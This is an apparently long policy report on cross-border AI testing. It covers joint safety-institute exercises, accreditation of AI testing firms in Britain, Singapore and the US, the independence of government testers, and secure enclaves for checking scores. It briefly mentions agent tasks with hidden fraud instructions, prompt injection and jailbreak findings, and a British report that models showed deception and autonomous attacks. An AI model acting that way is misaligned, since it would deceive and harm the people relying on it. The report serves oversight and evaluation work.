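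Human graders in different countries also reached different results. On the 25 vague or risky requests in English, Japan reported that the smaller agent passed seven (28 per cent), while Australia reported three (12 per cent). Singapore had run each model only once in each language, so the two institutes were presumably grading the same transcripts. Seah and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they mention that graders disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful and that some graders were more willing than others to mark a task as impossible to assess.

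The largest difference came from 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions. Kenya's institute reported that the large agent passed all 13 in Kiswahili, while Australia's reported that it passed only one (8 per cent) in Mandarin. The language, the translation or the graders could each have caused the difference, and the exercise can't separate them because each language usually had its own translators and graders. If Kenya and Australia had both graded the English transcripts for those tasks, they would have known whether they were applying the same standard.

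### Cybersecurity tests in three places

Britain led the other strand. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. They started with common settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then changed some settings to see which ones affected the results.

The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Model E solved about 68 per cent of Intercode tasks and 10 per cent of Cybench tasks. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference, partly because the agents found ways round a missing tool. Doubling the token limit hardly helped, but UK AISI later found that newer models improved a great deal with bigger token budgets. The participants' advice still applies to newer models. They recommended testing a comparable model first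 to find the point at which extra tokens stop helping.

The detailed results show that Model E did worse at high temperatures, the setting for how random a model's output is, while Model F hardly changed. The same report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap, so anyone who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

Some failures came from the test environment. A search for phrases such as "service unavailable" found signs of such problems in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13 per cent of Model E's. The instructions for one task said to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The participants recommend checking that every task is possible and considering whether to leave out tasks that repeatedly break.

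South Korea and Singapore have since run a smaller joint test of whether agents leak data during routine work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* explains that agents in the third exercise had struggled to handle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The two institutes therefore designed more realistic tasks and tools, in settings such as customer service.

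### Were these interlaboratory comparisons?

An interlaboratory comparison is a standard way for metrologists to find out whether laboratories' measurements agree. An organiser gives many laboratories the same item, such as a metal weight. Each laboratory measures it several times and submits its results without seeing anyone else's. The organiser then analyses how much the results vary. Accreditation bodies use these comparisons to check laboratories' competence.

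The analysis separates two sources of variation:

*s*<sub>R</sub>² = *s*<sub>r</sub>² + *s*<sub>L</sub>²

Here *s*<sub>r</sub> is the typical variation when one laboratory repeats its own measurement, *s*<sub>L</sub> is the variation between laboratories, and *s*<sub>R</sub> is the two combined. Suppose five laboratories each ask the same model the same 200 medicine questions ten times. If a laboratory's scores vary by 1 point from run to run and the laboratories differ by 3, the combined figure is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 points. More runs would barely help, so the laboratories would need to find out what they were doing differently.

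The Network's exercises had some parts of this design:

| | November 2024 | February 2025, languages | July 2025, fraud and leaks | July 2025, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared item** | One open model | Two open models | One closed model and one open | Two open models |
| **Who ran the main test** | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Singapore | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
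| **Repeated runs** | Not described | One graded run per language | One run per language and model | Ten attempts per task |
| **Results compared by institute** | Yes, for two benchmarks | No | Only in scattered figures for English | No |

The first exercise came closest, despite being the smallest, because its report is the only one that puts different institutes' scores on the same test side by side. But three laboratories are too few for a good estimate of the usual spread, and they produced their final maths scores after debugging their code together. Singapore's original score of 89.9 is a better guide to how far independent testers might disagree.

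In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated tests to see whether a different computing set-up would change the results. Vij and colleagues don't publish the two countries' scores beside Singapore's, so readers can't tell whether it did. The cybersecurity strand had three institutes and ten attempts per task, which would have suited a comparison between institutes well. But its main statistical model estimated the effects of tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but not the effect of the institute that ran the test.

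These gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Several institutes could download the same open model, run the same Inspect file and submit their results before anyone compared them. For tests in several languages, two institutes could grade a sample of the same responses in each language. A closed model would be less reliable for this, because its developer might change it between tests.

The exercises also had no reference value, because nobody knows a model's true rate of safe responses in Kiswahili. When laboratories compare how they weigh an object, by contrast, the organiser can often have its weight measured very accurately beforehand. Institutes testing a model can compare their scores only with one another's, and they may all share the same mistake. Three laboratories that used the Intercode task with the wrong file name would all have underestimated the agent, even if their scores agreed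 closely.

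## Who is competent to test: accrediting and certifying evaluators

Singapore's institute got a result on a maths test that was wrong by six points, and it found the error only because two other governments were running the same test. A hospital that buys a single test report has no such check. Suppose a Singapore hospital receives the British firm's report on the hospital assistant, which records six leaks in 500 attempts, and has never heard of the firm. The hospital could search the firm's logs for mistakes, but if its staff can do that, it has little need to hire a tester. Most buyers would rather rely on someone who has already checked that the firm knows how to test.

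### The usual chain of trust

A national accreditation body checks whether laboratories are competent to test kettles. Britain has UKAS, and Singapore has the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC), whose laboratory scheme dates from 1986. A laboratory applies for accreditation in particular tests, such as measuring how hot a kettle's handle gets. Assessors read its procedures, question its staff and watch them work. If the assessors are satisfied, the accreditation body accredits the laboratory for those tests alone and rechecks it at intervals.

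The assessors work from international standards, and four of them matter here:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Competent staff, impartiality, sound methods and clear reports |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Competent, impartial and consistent audits |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Extra requirements on top of 17021-1 |
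| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | How they assess and accredit everyone else |

ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard closest to the work of an AI tester. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, and compare its results with other laboratories' where it can. These practices would have helped with several faults in the institutes' joint tests, including Singapore's trouble extracting answers.

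Accreditation bodies also inspect one another. Those that pass sign an arrangement to recognise each other's accreditations. Until the end of 2025 there were two arrangements, one for laboratories under the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and one for certifiers under the International Accreditation Forum. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced on 1 January that it had replaced both bodies and would run a single arrangement. Existing accreditations carry over. In its guide *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, the American accreditation body ANAB says it expects laboratories and certifiers to be able to use the old marks until at least January 2029. The Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) is a full member of the new organisation, and ILAC lists it as a signatory for laboratory testing since November 2000.

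The arrangement binds the accreditation bodies that signed it but not hospitals or regulators, so UKAS's summary of the principle, "accredited once, accepted everywhere", is too strong. The new organisation advises regulators to refer to the arrangement in their laws and specifications, which would be unnecessary if acceptance were automatic. But the arrangement does spare a foreign buyer from investigating an unfamiliar laboratory, and hospitals already benefit from this because it covers medical testing.

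### Certified management systems

Britain and Singapore have both extended this chain to AI, but only for management systems. In February 2025, the Singapore Accreditation Council began accepting applications from bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. According to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025), it would assess these bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006. ISO/IEC (2025) published the finished 42006 later that year and noted that accreditation bodies can use it as their criteria. By September, APAC (2025), the group of Asia-Pacific accreditation bodies, had listed it as an endorsed document.

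UKAS started with a pilot in which its assessors watched certifiers carry out audits in the UK, the US, China and India. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certifiers were close to finishing and twelve more were applying. BSI was the first to be accredited. BSI (2025) announced its accreditation on 17 November and said that the Dutch national body had also accredited it. ISOQAR, another of the seven, has since been accredited too.

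Other accreditation bodies evaluate UKAS, UKAS accredits BSI, and BSI can certify the contractor that built the hospital assistant. A hospital in Singapore therefore has good reason to believe the resulting certificate, but the certificate may not cover what the hospital wanted to know.

Suppose the contractor's policy requires a leak test before every release and a manager's approval for any leak rate above 1 per cent. BSI's auditor checks the records, finds a test showing 1.2 per cent with the manager's signature, and asks how the manager reached the decision. The contractor has followed its policy. A leak rate of 4 per cent could also have complied, if the manager had approved it and recorded a reason. The auditor is checking how the contractor handles leaks, and doesn't need to prompt the assistant to do that.

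The test report's count of six leaks applies to one version of the assistant, and the contractor may replace the model next month. The certificate gives the hospital some assurance that the report can't, because a contractor with an audited procedure for changes is more likely to run the test again.

The organisations involved sometimes promise more than this. UKAS describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe", among other qualities. BSI, which sells the certificates, says they demonstrate that a client develops and manages its AI systems responsibly, transparently and ethically. An orderly procedure makes a safe product more likely but can't ensure one. A buyer who needs to know a leak rate still needs a competent tester to measure it.

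### Why Britain started with individuals

The UK government's 2025 roadmap compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance:

| Route | What someone checks | Advantages, according to the government | Drawbacks, according to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The person | Shows that a firm's staff are qualified; offers a career path | Depends on training that is still patchy; the profession's boundaries are unclear |
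| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | More consistent services; access to foreign markets | Slow and costly; hard to apply to bespoke work; may imply a consensus that doesn't exist |
| Accreditation | The firm | Credibility and visibility; access to foreign markets | Few suitable standards; services vary too much for general requirements |

The UK government chose a professional scheme for the near term and judged the market not yet mature enough for the other two options it considered. The scheme could start with AI auditors, whose work the government considers relatively well developed. One model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common standard of competence for cyber security professionals and recognises specialisms within the field.

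The government had evidence of a skills problem. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurance firms train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. Auditors also need an unusual mix of abilities because they must judge an AI system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

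It also had good reason to worry about freezing methods too early. If Britain had certified a way of testing chatbots in 2024, firms might now be using it on agents, where a test of the final answer misses much of what can go wrong. A well-trained person can adopt a better method the day after reading about it. Certification can also be slow. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, in which approval took an average of six months to a year. The hospital's contractor could change its model several times while it waited.

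But professional certification has the least to offer a buyer abroad. The government expects process certification and accreditation to open foreign markets, but makes no such claim for certifying individuals. A qualified auditor may work for a firm that allows two days for the job and keeps no logs. ISO/IEC 17025 covers how an organisation works, including matters like these.

A British professional certificate could eventually be recognised abroad, because the international accreditation arrangement includes bodies that certify people. No such certificate exists yet, and the consortium meant to develop the profession must first write a code of ethics and a skills framework.

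### Singapore's first five testing firms

Singapore accredits testing firms directly. On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive announced the first five companies accredited under the AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation runs the programme, which Josephine Teo had announced in May.

When Teo announced the programme at a conference, she said that the government wants companies to test their AI properly, and that they naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?" (Md Nur, *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*). According to Singapore's investment promotion agency, EDB (2026), the foundation thought nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm and saw an opportunity for Singapore to help set the standard. The British government had noticed the same gap but concluded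 that it was too soon for a programme like this.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, written before the launch, sets out five things that it assesses:

- *Technical competence:* whether the firm can perform the specific tests it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit.
- *Good standing:* a relevant track record, and a commitment to business activity in Singapore.
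- *Finances:* whether the firm can stay in business.
- *Operations:* whether it has the capacity to do the work.
- *Business scope:* whether the services it declares match what it can actually do.

The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications as a service, so a company that only sells testing software doesn't qualify. Firms pay nothing to apply or to be accredited. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply again and meet the criteria in force at that time.

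Each accreditation covers a documented scope. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive said that firms receive recognition for specific competencies and can't necessarily test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne. A firm might be accredited to test for invented facts but not for data leaks, so the hospital should ask to see the scope before it signs a contract.

The foundation acknowledges that accreditation doesn't guarantee that an AI system tested by one of these firms is safe. Accreditation also doesn't cover changes made after the test, risks that emerge later, differences between deployments, or problems in connecting to other companies' systems. The customer remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

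Two of those exclusions matter a great deal to a hospital in London. Its wards and patient records differ from those in Singapore, so even with an accredited firm's report on a Singapore hospital's assistant, the London hospital would still have to test its own connections.

The criteria also mix evidence of competence with business requirements. A buyer wants to know that a tester won't go bankrupt halfway through a contract, but sound finances have no bearing on whether the leak rate it reports is correct. The commitment to business activity in Singapore doesn't show competence either. It makes sense for a programme meant to build a local industry, but it excludes a London firm with no plans to operate in Singapore, however well that firm tests. Location did not prevent UKAS from assessing certifiers' work in China and India.

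Seven firms had expressed early interest in May, according to Md Nur. All five accredited firms were among them. The other two, Advai and Ernst & Young, may have applied later or not at all, so their absence from the accredited list doesn't show how hard the assessment was.

### Accreditation outside the international system

The foundation's published terms don't mention ISO/IEC 17025 or the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC). The programme seems to be separate from Singapore's national accreditation system, although both belong to the public sector. SAC has no laboratory field for AI. Its *Classification of Tests* (2026) lists ten fields, from civil engineering to functional food. The nearest is information technology testing, which includes gaming machines, IT products and cybersecurity. The list isn't exhaustive, and SAC invites laboratories with unusual work to get in touch, so an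 AI tester could ask SAC for an assessment.

For now, "accredited" has two meanings in Singapore. If SAC accredits a laboratory to test electrical equipment, UKAS has agreed to treat that accreditation as equal to its own. Nobody abroad has agreed to treat the AI Verify Foundation's accreditations that way, and no foreign accreditation body has inspected the foundation under the arrangement. A British hospital that wants to rely on one of the five firms has to decide whether it trusts the foundation.

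The foundation may well be competent to judge testing firms, since it has watched more AI applications being tested than most organisations have. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the foundation's sandbox had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May. The foundation also charges no fees, so it loses no income by turning a firm down. But it offers accredited firms introductions to customers and wants more of them in the market, which gives it some reason to be lenient.

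The most useful evidence would be how the firms perform on a test with a known answer. Laboratories call this proficiency testing, and they often express the result as

*z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the reference value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory, while a score above 3 or below −3 requires action.

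Suppose the foundation collected 400 of the hospital assistant's answers, and a panel of doctors agreed that 20 per cent were unacceptable. The foundation could send the answers to all five firms, ask each for a failure rate and set *σ* at 3 percentage points. A firm that reported 22 per cent would have a *z* of about 0.7. A firm that relied on a judge model as lenient as the one in the institutes' Japanese test would report about 10 per cent, giving a *z* of −3.3, and would then have to find out which unacceptable answers its judge model had missed.

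This would test only how well the firms grade answers. The foundation could also test whether they can find problems, by planting faults in a copy of the assistant and counting how many each firm discovered. Neither test requires a settled international standard, and a foreign buyer would learn more from the results than from the label "accredited".

### Is the market too immature?

Britain's objection is convincing if the aim is to accredit "AI assurance" as a whole. One firm reviews a bank's governance, another tests chatbots by attacking them, and a third measures bias in hiring. Requirements general enough to fit all three would be too vague to show that any of the firms was competent.

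Singapore's programme covers only technical tests of generative AI applications, and each firm is accredited for just some of them. Annual renewal lets the foundation update its criteria, which answers much of the worry about outdated methods. National accreditation bodies also work within narrow scopes, so Britain could have asked UKAS to begin with a single test.

In August 2026 CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, opened a similar accreditation for companies that test the security of generative AI. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* explains that these systems are open to attacks, such as prompt injection, that ordinary security testers may never have met. According to IoT Insider, CREST assesses a company's expertise, testing methods and governance. Security testing was an easy place to start, since companies have bought it for decades and CREST already accredited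 firms that did it. Still, CREST's decision suggests that parts of the market were ready for accreditation within a year of the British roadmap.

Buyers will have to check which CREST accreditation a firm holds. Weeks earlier, CREST had launched a different one, which Security World Market's *Crest launches additional cyber security AI standard* (2026) describes as covering how security firms use AI in their own work, so a firm could hold it without knowing how to test a client's chatbot.

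Singapore hasn't proved Britain wrong, though. The first accreditations are less than two months old, and nobody has shown that the five firms find more faults than their competitors or agree more closely with one another. The technical requirements are also loose. IMDA's Starter Kit lets each organisation choose its own tests and pass marks, so two firms could both satisfy it and report different leak rates for the same assistant. The foundation described its standard as a "meaningful and practical bar", but it may be practical without being very meaningful at first.

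On balance, Singapore's accreditation looks like the better approach for firms that test AI, as long as buyers use it to shortlist firms and don't take it as proof that a firm's results are right. Britain's work on skills is also worth doing, because laboratories need skilled staff to test competently. The two governments could have accredited firms and developed skills at the same time.

### What NIST accredits

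The United States has a government programme that could accredit AI testers, but it doesn't seem to do so yet. NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) accredits public and private laboratories in particular fields. NIST sets up a new field when people ask for one and show a need for it, then compiles the test standards and protocols that laboratories in that field must follow.

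NIST's *NVLAP General Application* (2026), revised in July, lists fields such as acoustical testing, asbestos and biometrics, but not artificial intelligence. Biometrics may be the closest, since face recognition now depends on AI, but a laboratory that can measure errors in matching faces hasn't shown that it can test an AI assistant for hospitals. The form has space for a foreign address, so a laboratory in London or Singapore could apply if NIST opened an AI field.

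NIST runs the tests itself in AITE, its newer evaluation programme. A developer gets a score from a respected laboratory, but no other laboratory gains recognition as a competent tester. NIST can test only a few of the thousands of AI applications on the market, so accrediting other testers would eventually help buyers more.

### Standards for the tests themselves

An accreditation body also needs a test method to assess a laboratory against. A standard for kettles, for example, can specify where to put the thermometer and how long to boil the water. For AI testing, ISO and IEC are working on the 42119 series, and Singapore proposed Part 8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, in April 2026.

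Part 8 is still a new proposal. Enterprise Singapore announced it for discussion at that month's meeting in Singapore of the ISO and IEC committee on AI, which it expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts to attend. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication. The proposal builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox, so Singapore's accredited firms may find the finished standard familiar. Enterprise Singapore also manages SAC's accreditation programme, so it is well placed to make the standard a field in which laboratories can be accredited.

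How much Part 8 helps will depend on how specific it is. If its instructions are as general as "use enough prompts" and "check the judge model", an assessor can confirm that a laboratory did both, but two laboratories could still get very different leak rates. If it specifies how to calculate the number of prompts and how closely a judge has to agree with human graders, accreditation would be much stronger evidence that laboratories' results are comparable. National delegations may find the vaguer version easier to agree on.

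Some existing documents are even further from being usable in this way. BSI's algorithm auditing service draws on ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias, and the UK government has suggested that someone could develop a certification against it. But 24027 is a technical report, a type of document that offers information and sets no requirements, so someone would first have to write them.

Accreditation bodies can start now, because ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use its own method if it can show that the method works. UKAS or SAC could accredit a laboratory for a task as narrow as extracting planted record numbers from a chatbot, as long as the laboratory showed that it reliably finds leaks.

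## Independence and openness: can another country check the result?

Accreditation shows that a laboratory can test well, but not that it is free to report what it finds. Suppose a skilled British tester discovers that the hospital assistant leaks patients' data, but the contractor's lawyers delete the leak rate before anyone else reads the report. A hospital in Singapore that received the report would be misled, even though the testing was competent.

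A foreign authority would want a testing body to have three properties:

- *Independence from the developer:* the developer doesn't choose the tests, edit the findings or decide whether to release them.
- *Independence from political direction:* politicians may decide what the body works on, but they don't influence its results or hold back the inconvenient ones.
- *Openness:* the body discloses enough for a competent outsider to check its work.

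Openness can partly make up for a lack of independence. Even when a developer pays for a test, a sceptic can run it again if the tester releases the questions, settings and transcripts. With only a score, readers have little besides the tester's reputation to judge the result by.

Open reports can still mislead if a government publishes only the results it likes. It could test ten models, for example, and publish three results, each fully documented. A foreign authority therefore also needs to know which tests the government ran but didn't publish.

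Private testing is weakest on independence from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside firms they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation, funding and independence. Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, which gives foreign authorities a good reason to consider their results.

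### What a tester can reasonably keep secret

Keeping test questions secret makes tests better, because models are less likely to have seen the questions in training. Other material is dangerous to publish, such as a transcript of an AI agent breaking into a network, which is partly a set of instructions for doing so.

A tester can usually disclose something useful in place of what it withholds:

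| Withheld | Why | What the tester can publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Models may learn the answers | The number of questions, how experts wrote them and a few retired examples |
| Transcripts of dangerous tasks | They could help an attacker | The protocol, success rates, number of attempts and uncertainty |
| A technique that defeats a safeguard | The developer needs time to fix the fault | The type of technique and how long it took to find |
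| A model's inner workings | Trade secrets | The exact version tested and the access that testers had |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of how much a government can disclose. The 21-page report on the Chinese model finds its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. NIST's summary shows 95 per cent ranges on its main chart and refers readers to appendices on method. It also explains the chart's scale, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. With 400 more points, a model with an even chance of solving a task would have about a 91 per cent chance.

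Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a laboratory in London or Singapore could test the same model and see whether it agreed.

### The American centre in 2026

CAISI released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July 2026, more than a month after officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing such work.

The change followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

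A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The pause came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing in private. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

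Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that published findings help later researchers, and praised the centre's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Despite the pause, the centre has published the GLM-5.2 assessment, its draft on uplift and, according to NIST, practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. But a foreign government can't learn from guidance what happened when the centre tested a particular model.

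The GLM-5.2 exception is also awkward because if the centre publishes reports on Chinese models but not American ones, foreign readers will get a distorted picture even if every figure is right. NIST says the centre's mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A British regulator could therefore be relying on a body whose job includes opposing rules that the regulator might make. That is a good reason to ask for the evidence, but it doesn't mean the measurements are biased. The GLM-5.2 report included findings in the model's favour, such as apparently better resistance to jailbreaking than other Chinese open models.

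The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Its director Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left in April after four days. The administration pushed him out, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department expected to name a replacement within weeks, but in November NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running the centre.

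The centre's change of name to CAISSI matters much less, although anyone looking for its reports now has to search for both names.

### The unpublished testing framework

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release. On 3 August a White House official said the tests were ready. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they measure hacking ability, and that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

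The next day, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, went to the White House to review the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only companies at the meeting would get the details. The framework excludes models that anyone can download, and the level of hacking ability that brings a model within its scope is classified.

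Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for it. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. Two weeks after the suit, the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. The national cyber director's office has since refused to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

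The White House has argued that there are legitimate reasons to keep parts of the evaluation secret, TechRadar reports. This is convincing for the hacking tasks and for results that would point attackers to a useful model, but much less so for the list of participants, the general form of the metrics, or the rules on who sees a result. Knowing that the tests include ten attempts per task, for example, would help a British official interpret them but would be of little use to an attacker.

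The administration can also point out that the June order rules out using the framework as a mandatory licence, but developers may find it hard to refuse in practice. 高 quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement a system of "soft compliance" because companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline, and OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If test results can influence decisions like these, officials and companies both have a stake in the results, so outsiders have more need to see how the testers reached them.

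### Would closeness to the White House help?

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

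Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since it receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Giving an agent 100 million tokens per attempt, as UK AISI did in its simulated network attacks, and ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks would use 40 billion tokens per model. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $200,000, or 2 per cent of the centre's annual budget, excluding staff. Developers could provide the tokens free, but the centre would then depend on the companies it was testing.

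The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

More money would probably improve the tests, but it wouldn't make them easier for another country to trust. The Associated Press gives no example of the White House changing a finding, but outsiders couldn't tell if it did as long as the reports remain unpublished. Members of both parties in Congress are concerned about this. In October, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

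### Britain: more money and more published results

UK AISI also depends on developers, because they can refuse it access to their next model. That gives the institute a reason to be tactful, and a foreign reader can't tell what it left out. Still, it hasn't been very tactful so far. It has published findings on jailbreaks, and according to 高, it warned in a report just before the White House meeting in August that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks.

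A budget of roughly $80 million a year also helps, because the institute can hire its own specialists, build its own simulated networks and repeat expensive tests. It can then disagree with a developer on the basis of its own evidence.

UK AISI's political independence is less secure. The institute never gained its planned arm's-length status, and it now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. On paper, it is closer to the head of government than CAISI is. A minister who wanted to delay an embarrassing report would face few formal obstacles. The main evidence against interference is that the institute keeps publishing unwelcome findings, and a future government could quickly stop this.

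UK AISI's papers are often detailed enough to criticise. Repeating its cyberattack study would require the simulated networks, but a foreign specialist can judge the design without them.

The British and American centres have sometimes tested together. CAISI worked with UK AISI to find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and NIST refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed. In joint tests, each government can watch the other's work. Singapore and everyone else have to rely on what the participants choose to publish, and in this case much of the public account came from the developers.

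### Singapore: industry members and confidential results

The AI Verify Foundation's parent, IMDA, both regulates and promotes the digital industry. Technology companies have belonged to the foundation since IMDA launched it in June 2023. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce were among its first "premier" members, who help set its direction.

Their involvement helps because companies know where their products fail and are more likely to use tests they helped design. But some of these companies sell the models inside the applications being tested, and the foundation also accredits the testers. A foreign buyer would reasonably want to know whether members can influence the accreditation criteria or block a change that would make their products look worse.

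In Singapore's sandbox, individual results stay between the company and the tester. Political interference with them is less of a concern because officials can't easily suppress a result they never receive, such as a leak rate. But this confidentiality also prevents a hospital in London from checking the result.

In 2024 Singapore's government made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI Safety Institute, which puts some distance between the institute and IMDA. The results of the institute's joint tests with other countries are probably the easiest of Singapore's results to check, because the reports describe the tasks and give failure rates.

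| | UK AISI | AI Verify Foundation | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual funding** | About $80 million | No comparable figure | $10 million |
| **Place in government** | Cabinet Office | Subsidiary of IMDA | NIST, with a reported informal line to the White House |
| **Main dependence on industry** | Voluntary access to models | Industry members and voluntary participants | Voluntary access to models |
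| **Published results** | Papers and summaries, without the most sensitive details | Case studies, without individual results | Reports on models reportedly paused in June; one on a Chinese model in July |

### Checking a result without seeing the model or the questions

Suppose UK AISI has 1,000 secret questions about network security, and a model answers 80 per cent of them correctly. Singapore wants to check the score, but UK AISI won't release the questions and the developer won't release the model.

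A secure enclave could help if its hardware kept out even the computer's owner. The check would work as follows:

1. Britain, Singapore and the developer read the test program and approve it.
2. Britain loads its questions into the enclave in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with its model.
3. The hardware signs a record of the program that is running. The program adds a "hash" of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
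4. The program runs the test and releases only the score.

Singapore can then confirm that the approved program produced the score from those files, without the developer seeing the questions or either government seeing the model's inner workings.

Britain and the United States have both explored this kind of testing with OpenMined, the non-profit in UK AISI's enclave pilot. NIST's *Announcement* describes a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined on secure evaluations. OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse private information without seeing it, according to ExecutiveGov. Sharing a partner might help the two governments adopt a common method, though neither has announced a routine service for foreign authorities.

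Enclaves have several weaknesses. Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware. The developer could load a safer model than the one it sells, unless someone compares the two models' file hashes. And if the test is flawed, the score will be too, even if the enclave calculates it correctly. In the joint maths exercise, the institutes needed the transcripts to explain Singapore's low score, so a useful enclave would need to let approved staff read at least some of them.

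In principle, cryptography can replace the trusted hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a particular model gave particular answers without revealing the model. But producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so enclaves look more practical for large models.

A simpler option is to let a few Singapore officials inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. Britain would publish a hash of the full question file before the test, so that it couldn't secretly drop difficult questions afterwards. Singapore would then choose 50 of the 1,000 questions at random and mark the model's answers itself. If Britain had marked 100 answers wrongly, Singapore would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding a mistake. If Britain had marked only ten wrongly, the chance would be about 40 per cent, but ten errors could change the score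 by no more than one percentage point. Singapore would see only 5 per cent of the questions, and neither government would need special hardware.

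## Mutual recognition: precedents, current agreements and missing conditions

Singapore could check one British score by marking a random sample of 50 answers, but it would have to negotiate access again for the next model. So would every other country that wanted to rely on British tests. Governments use recognition agreements to avoid these repeated negotiations. Each government promises to accept certain results from certain foreign testers, and investigates only when something seems wrong.

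The Network's ten members would need 45 such agreements to cover every pair. A single arrangement with common rules would be easier to run, but ten governments take longer to agree on rules than two.

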